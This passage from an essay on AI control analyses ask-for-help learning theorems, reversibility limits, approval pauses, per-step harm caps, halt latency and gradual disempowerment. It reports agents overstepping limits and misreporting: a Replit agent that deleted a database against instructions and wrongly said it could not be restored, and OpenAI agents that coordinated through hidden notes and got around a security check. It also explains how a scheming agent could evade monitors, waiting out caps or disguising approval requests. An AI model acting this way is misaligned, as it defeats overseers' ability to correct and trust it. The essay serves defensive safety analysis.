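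After each action, the software also adjusts its level of caution, λ, by η(ℓ − α), where η is a step size, ℓ is the observed harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is the rate of harm the developers will accept. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one bad one. This keeps the long-run average of harm at or below 5%, provided that raising λ far enough makes the agent safe. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had made adversarial, and the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the target.

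But the guarantee covers only an average. The scale stops at 1, so a decisive defection would count as much as any other completely bad outcome, and nobody could increase λ afterwards. Like Christiano's regret bound for low-stakes settings, the guarantee works only if people can tolerate the mistakes the system learns from.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

An agent learning by trial and error can't find out that an action is fatal without taking it. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to no reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so no method of learning can guarantee a good result.

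The obvious solution is to let the agent ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out how much this helps. In their model, an agent faces *T* situations in turn, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. The agent's regret over *T* steps, R*ₜ*, is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. An agent that asks every time is safe but useless, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell also want the proportion of steps on which it asks to approach zero as the run gets longer.

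They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the AI takes the mentor's action from situation *x*′ in situation *x*, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the right action by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′.

Even so, their Theorem 4.1 is discouraging:

*The worst-case expected regret of any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T goes to 1 as T goes to infinity.*

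In some environments, the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section is useless in the next. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent guesses wrongly half the time. The average risk of catastrophe is then only about 1 in 80,000 per step, but over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 4 in a million.

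The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't permanent. This can mean that the set of possible rules has a finite VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible the rules are, and that the situations are σ-smooth, meaning that they don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. (A stricter limit on the rules, finite Littlestone dimension, removes the need for smoothness.) Theorem 5.2 then gives an algorithm for two possible actions that achieves

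expected regret of O((*dL*/σ) × *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) × log *T*)

expected queries of O(*T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) × ((*d*/σ) log *T* + *D*^*n*))

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and *D* is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. The paper extends the result to more than two actions. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but asks for help when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it was about to take. Standard learning keeps mistakes rare, while asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

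As the planned run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the rate at which it asks both go to zero. This is much stronger than a guarantee about average risk. The agent can achieve it because it knows the length of the run in advance (or can work around not knowing it) and sets a stricter standard of familiarity for longer runs.

Avoiding catastrophe is easy for an agent that never does anything, so a follow-up asked whether an agent could also do useful work. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, considered environments where an action can permanently change which states the agent can reach, and nobody ever resets it. Regret now means the reward the mentor would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Under similar assumptions, Theorem 10 in the smooth case gives

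expected regret of O(*L* × *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* log *T* + 1/σ))

expected queries of O(*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* + 1/σ + E[*D*^*n*]))

where E[*D*^*n*] is the expected value of *D*^*n*. Both grow more slowly than *T*, so the agent comes to perform almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first formal proof that an agent can do so in an unknown, unlimited environment where errors may be permanent.

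The proof settles a question of principle, but the algorithm is far from practical. Ignoring constants, an agent in a one-dimensional world would ask for help about 32,000 times in a million steps. With ten dimensions, it would ask on more than half of the steps and need about 10^44 steps to bring the rate down to 1%. Real situations have many more than ten relevant features. Starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

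The agent also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar each situation is. Plaut describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun. An agent had learned to run to the right because the coin was always there, and when the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ran past it. The best methods for deciding when to ask for help did moderately well, but several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random.

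He also describes a later result by Liaw and Plaut, in which the agent has no mentor but can always fall back on a safe action that earns no reward. It learns to act usefully by exploring outwards from familiar situations. The theorem requires that rewards never drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A decisive opportunity could break both conditions. For example, an agent might meet a situation almost identical to yesterday's, except that nobody can stop it any more.

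All these theorems describe an agent that asks for help whenever its algorithm tells it to. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends developers to make asking for help part of training, so that the agent remains unsure of its true objective and has a reason to ask. That could make misalignment less likely, but it doesn't expose or restrain an agent that is already scheming.

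### What companies and users do now

Developers already treat irreversible steps differently from others, though mostly through instructions to their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, asks for special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructs its models to limit side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

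Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a 2026 study of how people use its agents, Anthropic classified 0.8% of actions as irreversible. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives messages to outside recipients as an example, and reports that most other actions had restricted permissions or human involvement. As tasks became more complex, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These findings are encouraging about ordinary mistakes but less informative about defection, because the share of actions that are irreversible doesn't measure how much harm those actions could do.

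An accident in July 2025 shows how badly an agent can judge what it can undo. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that it couldn't restore the data, but when he tried the restore function himself, it worked. Replit then began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

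In the other case, Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before. Moving files is normally among the safest things an agent can do, and a rule against irreversible actions would almost certainly have allowed it.

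### An email that nobody could unsend

Users seem to care about irreversibility too. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, it wrote and sent an email to a professor. In another, which the researchers considered higher-stakes, it identified the final version of an assignment and checked that nothing was missing. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

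| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first | Success of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the email | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Checking the assignment | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One acknowledged that he had told it to send the email, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review the message. The researchers call this "delegation regret" because the students objected to the agent acting without approval even when they liked the result.

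The comparison is suggestive, but irreversibility is only one possible explanation. The email also went to another person, and the students thought the agent had done that task less well, which could lower trust by itself. Pochampally and colleagues label both tasks irreversible, since a student can't take back a submitted assignment. But the agent only checked the assignment and left the final step to the student, which may explain the difference. The study had 20 students from one department, so it is better evidence that people want to approve certain actions than evidence of which ones.

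### Who decides what is reversible?

Limiting an AI to reversible actions would remove decisive opportunities if somebody correctly identified and blocked every irreversible action. But a capable AI may understand the consequences of its actions better than the people who write the rules. It might know that a small change to shared software will spread to thousands of companies before anyone looks at it, while the people approving the change see an edit that takes one click to undo. Claude Mythos 5's upload to PyPI was partly like this, because deleting a package from a website doesn't remove it from the computers that have already installed it.

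An agent could also cause harm that is hard to undo through steps that are each reversible when it takes them. Suppose the bookkeeping agent changes the phone number for recovering the bank password, moves the payment alerts to a folder nobody reads, and adds a new supplier. The firm could undo any of these changes the same day. If it notices none of them for a month, it may no longer be able to log in to undo them. OpenAI's long-running model got around a security check in a similar way, through steps that each looked acceptable. A good limit would have to account for the combined effect of the agent's recent actions, which is much harder than sorting actions one at a time.

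Turner and colleagues' penalty would in principle apply to each gain in the agent's power. But it needs an accurate model of what the agent could do next, and developers would probably have to get that model from an AI as well.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If a treatment is killing a patient who might also die without it, a medical agent limited to reversible actions can neither recommend stopping the treatment nor let it continue. The limit also rules out surgery, signing contracts, publishing research, and nearly all communication with the outside world. Even an excellent assistant at the bookkeeping firm couldn't make a final payment to a supplier.

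The firm would eventually be tempted to lift the limit, and doing so would restore the full stakes gap. A patient agent could have kept to reversible actions until it got control of the payments.

### Pausing for approval

The firm could let the agent prepare irreversible actions but require a person to approve each one. The agent would still do nearly all of the work, and the firm would never have to lift the limit. Using Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for the share of actions that are irreversible, an agent taking 10,000 actions would stop 80 times. An accountant who spent five minutes on each request would need less than seven hours. The firm could also make many of these actions reversible, for example by holding emails for ten minutes before sending them or keeping deleted files for a month.

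Some evidence suggests that this kind of caution reduces helpfulness very little. In an experiment that Plaut describes, researchers gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. On scales from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. The experiment didn't test a plain reminder to be safe on its own, so the option to quit may not explain all of the improvement. Asking a person should reduce helpfulness even less than quitting does, as long as somebody is there to answer.

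This convincingly answers the complaint about lost value, at least for current agents. It doesn't solve the problem of recognition, since neither the agent nor the software will trigger a pause at a step that nobody has identified as irreversible. The approver also has to understand the request. People who have approved 79 sensible payments in a row may not read the eightieth carefully, and a scheming agent would have a strong reason to make its request look like the others.

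Approvers could refuse anything they don't fully understand. That would be a sound rule for a firm whose agent pays bills, because an accountant can follow nearly everything it does. But it would block much of the work people want from an agent that designs drugs or writes security software beyond any human expert's ability.

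## Capping what each step can cost

An accountant can refuse any payment she doesn't understand, but she has to read the request first. A cap gives her less to review. If the bank rejects every payment above $200 from the agent, nobody has to work out what a larger payment was for or whether the firm could have recovered the money.

The proposal limits the harm any single decision can do to ρ, the per-step cap. A firm would limit how much money an agent can move at once, which systems it can reach and what it can do in them. Money is the easiest of these to limit, but a $200 payment limit makes ρ $200 only if the agent has no other route to anything valuable. The bookkeeping firm would therefore keep its bank password where the agent can't reach it. It would also have the bank enforce the limit, since an agent could rewrite a limit stored in the firm's own software.

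### Total exposure

A firm that knows ρ still doesn't know how much it could lose. Losses continue until somebody corrects the agent, and every copy of the agent may be causing them. The quantity to limit is the total exposure, the most that all the copies together could cost before correction:

total exposure = *N* × *m* × ρ

If there are *N* copies and each makes *m* decisions within the latency, then the latency counted across all the copies is *k* = *N* × *m* decisions. Total exposure is therefore ρ*k*, the same product that has to be small for Christiano's regret bound to be useful.

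Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI model, each copy makes 100 decisions before anyone corrects it, and no decision can cost more than $50. The company could lose up to 10,000 × 100 × $50, or $50 million. A manager who saw only the $50 cap would probably approve it without much thought. To reduce the maximum loss to $1 million through the cap alone, he would have to lower the cap to $1. He could also keep the $50 cap and run only 200 copies, or find a way to correct all 10,000 after two decisions each.

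Exposure can grow while the cap stays the same. Doubling the number of copies doubles the company's exposure, and an agent that can start new copies of itself can do so without asking. Lowering the cap can also lengthen the latency, because people are slower to notice a missing $5 than a missing $5,000. Halving ρ does not make the company safer if it also doubles the time it takes to spot a theft.

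The company therefore also needs to limit total spending across all the copies. If they draw on one budget of $1 million, and software blocks any payment that would exceed it, they can't spend more than $1 million however many copies there are. Software has to enforce the limit because a policy document alone can't block a payment.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, through millions of mostly small trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how this happened.

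Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July it installed new code on the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on August 1, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested Power Peg again.

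On the morning of August 1, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and filled them over and over. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost an average of only about $115 per trade.

Knight did have limits. One kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the best price on the market, but it didn't cover these 212 orders or limit how many trades the router could make. Another capped the position at $2 million in the account where the unwanted shares piled up. At a steady rate, those shares would have reached the cap in less than a second, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the router. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and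 fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic control, because some trading strategies elsewhere in the firm shut down when their losses got too large.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

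Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, which could have exposed many faults. It didn't expose this one because the orders that triggered Power Peg only started arriving when the new programme began.

The router was merely broken, whereas an agent that wanted to do harm could have picked the most damaging trades and avoided anything that generated emails.

### Copies that fail together

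Only one of Knight's eight servers was faulty, whereas a fault in an AI model is usually present in every copy.

Suppose each of the company's 10,000 copies has a 1% chance of failing in any month and costs $5,000 when it does. If the copies fail independently, about 100 fail each month and the company loses about $500,000. A month with more than 150 failures would be extraordinarily rare. Now suppose instead that the copies share a fault that has a 1% chance each month of making them all fail at once. The average monthly loss is still $500,000, but the company typically loses nothing for years and then $50 million in a single month. A company with $5 million in reserve could cope with the steady losses but not with a sudden loss of $50 million.

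A shared fault might appear when a tax form changes, or when a software update reaches every copy in the same hour. Misaligned copies might also defect together, and they wouldn't need to communicate if the same event convinced each of them that the time was right, as in Carlsmith's correlation advantages. They might also find a way to communicate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked together for months before the Hugging Face break-in, leaving one another notes on a message board that the staff didn't know about.

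The company could divide the work among four different models, each running 2,500 copies. A fault in one model could then cost the company at most $12.5 million instead of $50 million. This only helps if the other models don't share the fault, and models trained on much the same text by similar methods may well share some. A single budget for all the copies is more dependable because it works whether or not the models fail together, but it can only cover things that software can count, such as dollars, emails or deleted files.

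### Noticing, halting and retraining

The other way to reduce exposure is to shorten the latency. Correcting an AI involves detecting the problem, halting the copies, retraining the model and, where possible, undoing the damage. A company can be fast at one of these tasks and slow at the others.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers every job in the company's research infrastructure that runs a model. It is also designed to stop the models if it goes down itself, which is a sensible default.

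But the 35-second halt begins only after somebody has decided to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gives targets for the slower steps before it. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the job. Together with the halt, these steps take about an hour, and the halt accounts for about 1% of that time.

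The table applies these times to the company with 10,000 copies and a $50 cap, assuming each copy makes one decision a minute and retraining takes two weeks.

| Stage | Time | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing the alert | 30 minutes | $15 million |
| Ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | $15 million |
| Halting the copies | 35 seconds | $0.3 million |
| Retraining while the copies are halted | 2 weeks | None |
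| Retraining while the copies keep working | 2 weeks | $10 billion |

In Christiano's model, the latency lasts until retraining is complete because the AI keeps working in the meantime. Halting the copies greatly reduces the exposure, but the company loses two weeks of work. A laboratory can usually tolerate that, but a hospital that relied on the agents to run its pharmacy might have to choose between using faulty copies and having none.

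The halt also has to work when somebody needs it. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) explains that OpenAI was slow to stop its agent in the September 20 incident because the training run failed to stop automatically and staff had to end it by hand. In the table's example, a delay of two and a half hours would add $75 million of exposure.

Two days before that incident, California's governor had ordered state officials to promote a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The checks may be the most useful part of the order. Some experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and, as Stan notes, their developer may not control all of those centres. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so its speed doesn't show how quickly the company could stop every copy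 its customers use.

Detection remains the hardest part to speed up. It also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. The 30-minute target is measured from when the monitoring system picks something up, and a scheming agent would try to avoid detection. If it succeeds, there is no upper limit on the latency or the exposure.

### A thousand small steps

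Even if every cap holds, a long series of small steps can end badly. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change, whether in government, infrastructure or people's own decisions, would take thousands of days and happen in tiny steps. He thought AI could still cause huge trouble there if people couldn't understand what it was doing.

Something similar could happen at the bookkeeping firm. Suppose the agent reorganizes the accounts a little every week. Each change saves a few dollars in fees, so no week shows a loss, and the accountant approves every change. After five years, the accountant has retired, only the agent can follow the books, and replacing it would cost more than the firm can afford.

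By Christiano's definition, each of those changes did cause a loss, because U includes all the later consequences of a decision, and every change made the firm a little more dependent. If each of 1,000 steps removed 0.1% of people's remaining ability to correct an AI, they would end up with about 37% of it. A payment limit doesn't cap this loss, and nobody can set a limit that does, because nobody knows how to measure it.

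Christiano hoped to find a training objective that uses the model's knowledge. If the agent can predict that nobody else will be able to understand the books, the objective should penalize the change. Current models often get full marks for work that only looks good, which suggests that developers don't have such an objective yet.

A simpler answer is to check the total effect of the changes, since slow decline leaves time to do so. Once a year, the firm could hire an outside accountant to run the books for a week without the agent. If she managed it easily one year and struggled the next, the firm would know something was wrong, even if it couldn't tell which change caused the problem. This works well for a bookkeeping firm, but it is hard to imagine a country running its economy without AI for a week as a test.

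### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI schemes or seizes power. Societies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments can't function without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

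If AI does most of this work, the state and the economy will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The obvious remedies can make things worse. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people come to rely on the state even though it no longer needs them.

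Caps on harm do very little about this, because each step benefits whoever takes it and involves no defection that a cap could limit. A firm that replaces a clerk with a cheaper agent saves money, and the agent may do the job honestly for as long as the firm exists.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical that everyone would lose power this way. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and computers, and they could tax whatever AIs earned. The paper considers it likelier that power would be concentrated among a few people, which would be bad for the rest but different from everybody losing control. It also questions whether the few people running the leading states and AI companies would let competition ruin them if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. It estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as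 either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* answered a similar point in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* with the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make irrevocable threats. He wasn't certain which, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

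Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, he argues, whereas people who dislike where a technology is heading usually organize against it. Recent events lend this some support. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order a dangerous AI system to slow down or stop. But Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to make the future calm, and he thinks some of the worst disruption could come from people's reactions to the mere expectation of advanced AI.

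*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can deal with slow problems as they emerge, when they will understand them better and have AI to help. This reply is most persuasive when the harm is visible and falls on people who still have some power, and less so when people are losing the ability to respond. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to measure how much influence people have lost, which would at least quantify the cumulative loss that a cap on individual steps misses.

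### Work that doesn't come in small pieces

Some work can't be done under a low cap. If the bookkeeping firm buys a building for $20 million, it could have the agent send 100,000 payments of $200, but the cap would then protect nothing, because the firm would still be committing $20 million.

A company that wants an agent to repair security flaws on all its servers has to give it control of those servers. For routine repairs, the agent can work on one server at a time, and people can check each one before the agent moves on. But if an attack is spreading through the network within minutes, the agent needs access to everything at once, which would let it do as much damage as the attacker. An agent training a new AI model could likewise run each small experiment under a tight budget, but somebody eventually has to decide whether the finished model is good enough to use, and that decision may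 depend on evidence only the agent understands.

People can often split the preparation of a large decision into small pieces and make the final choice themselves. An agent might draft a merger agreement clause by clause, with no authority to sign anything. The person who signs still has to judge whether the clauses together make a good deal. If she can't, the agent could still get her to sign a bad one, even though the cap limits what it can do itself.

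Tasks seem hardest to divide when their value depends on acting quickly, on wide access or on a judgement about the whole. These are also among the tasks for which people would most like a very capable AI. Nobody has good figures on their share of the economy, so it is hard to say how much a permanent system of caps would cost.

### What competition does to caps

Caps cost money even when they work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They expect states to face similar pressure, especially in defence.

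Suppose two equally large companies use agents, and caps limit one to 10% growth a year while its uncapped rival grows at 15%. After ten years, the capped company's share of their combined business would fall from 50% to 39%. A smaller share of the work would then be done under caps, even though neither company had changed its policy.

This assumes that running without caps is profitable, which isn't always true. Knight Capital lost $460 million in one morning because it lacked a control, and that money would have paid for many safeguards. But a company can skip its controls for years before anything goes wrong, and in the meantime it looks better run than its rivals. If the failure mostly harms other people, the company may never pay for all the damage.

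A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the pressure. From 2011, the SEC required brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls that blocked orders above preset limits, and required their chief executives to certify every year that the controls complied. But Knight's broken system operated under this rule for more than a year. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A legal duty to have caps is therefore a weak protection unless somebody tests whether the caps stop anything.

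### Caps replace trust

Where caps are practical, they can make even a misaligned agent useful. Suppose an agent secretly wants money for itself, but also values its continued work for the company at the equivalent of $10,000. Under the $50 cap, it can steal at most $5,000 in the 100 decisions before somebody halts it, so it does better by working honestly. The company gets good work from an agent that would steal from it under other conditions, and doesn't need to know that the agent is misaligned.

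For the same reason, the company can't find out what this agent would do without the cap. Both it and an aligned agent would behave well under the cap, so the company couldn't tell them apart even after a million honest tasks, as with the patient agent in the earlier trials.

The company could make the test more informative by raising the cap to $500. A bad agent could then steal $50,000, and would do so unless it was waiting for a larger prize. But across 10,000 copies, the company could lose $500 million. The cap would have to be high enough to tempt a bad agent and low enough for the company to survive if the agent gave in, but no cap meets both conditions when the opportunity is decisive.

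Not every misaligned agent values its job. One that wants only a decisive opportunity may work honestly just because it hopes the company will someday lift the caps. If the company could convince it that the caps were permanent, it would have no reason to wait and might take whatever it could get immediately. Continued honesty would then be real evidence of alignment. But the company could use that evidence only by lifting the caps, and the evidence depends on the agent believing that the company never will.

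A cap that makes theft unattractive to one copy may fail to deter 10,000 copies acting together. If each steals $5,000 and they pool the money, they have $50 million, which can buy things that $5,000 can't, such as enough computers to run without the company's permission.

A cap on the damage each step can do makes trust unnecessary while the cap is in place, but it gives no grounds for trust once the cap is lifted. A shopkeeper who empties the till every hour can manage with a dishonest clerk, but even after ten years he won't know whether the clerk is honest. If he then gives the clerk the combination to the safe because nothing has ever gone missing, he does so without having seen how the clerk behaves when there is a lot to steal.

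People rely on similar limits with one another. Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that no human today could take over the world alone, although some large groups might be able to if they acted together. He asks how much of our comfort with this depends on those people's good values, how much depends on other things, and whether those other things would also hold for AI. Soldiers have to sleep, disagree with one another, and often have families in the country they would be seizing. Identical AI agents might have none of these limits unless people built them in.
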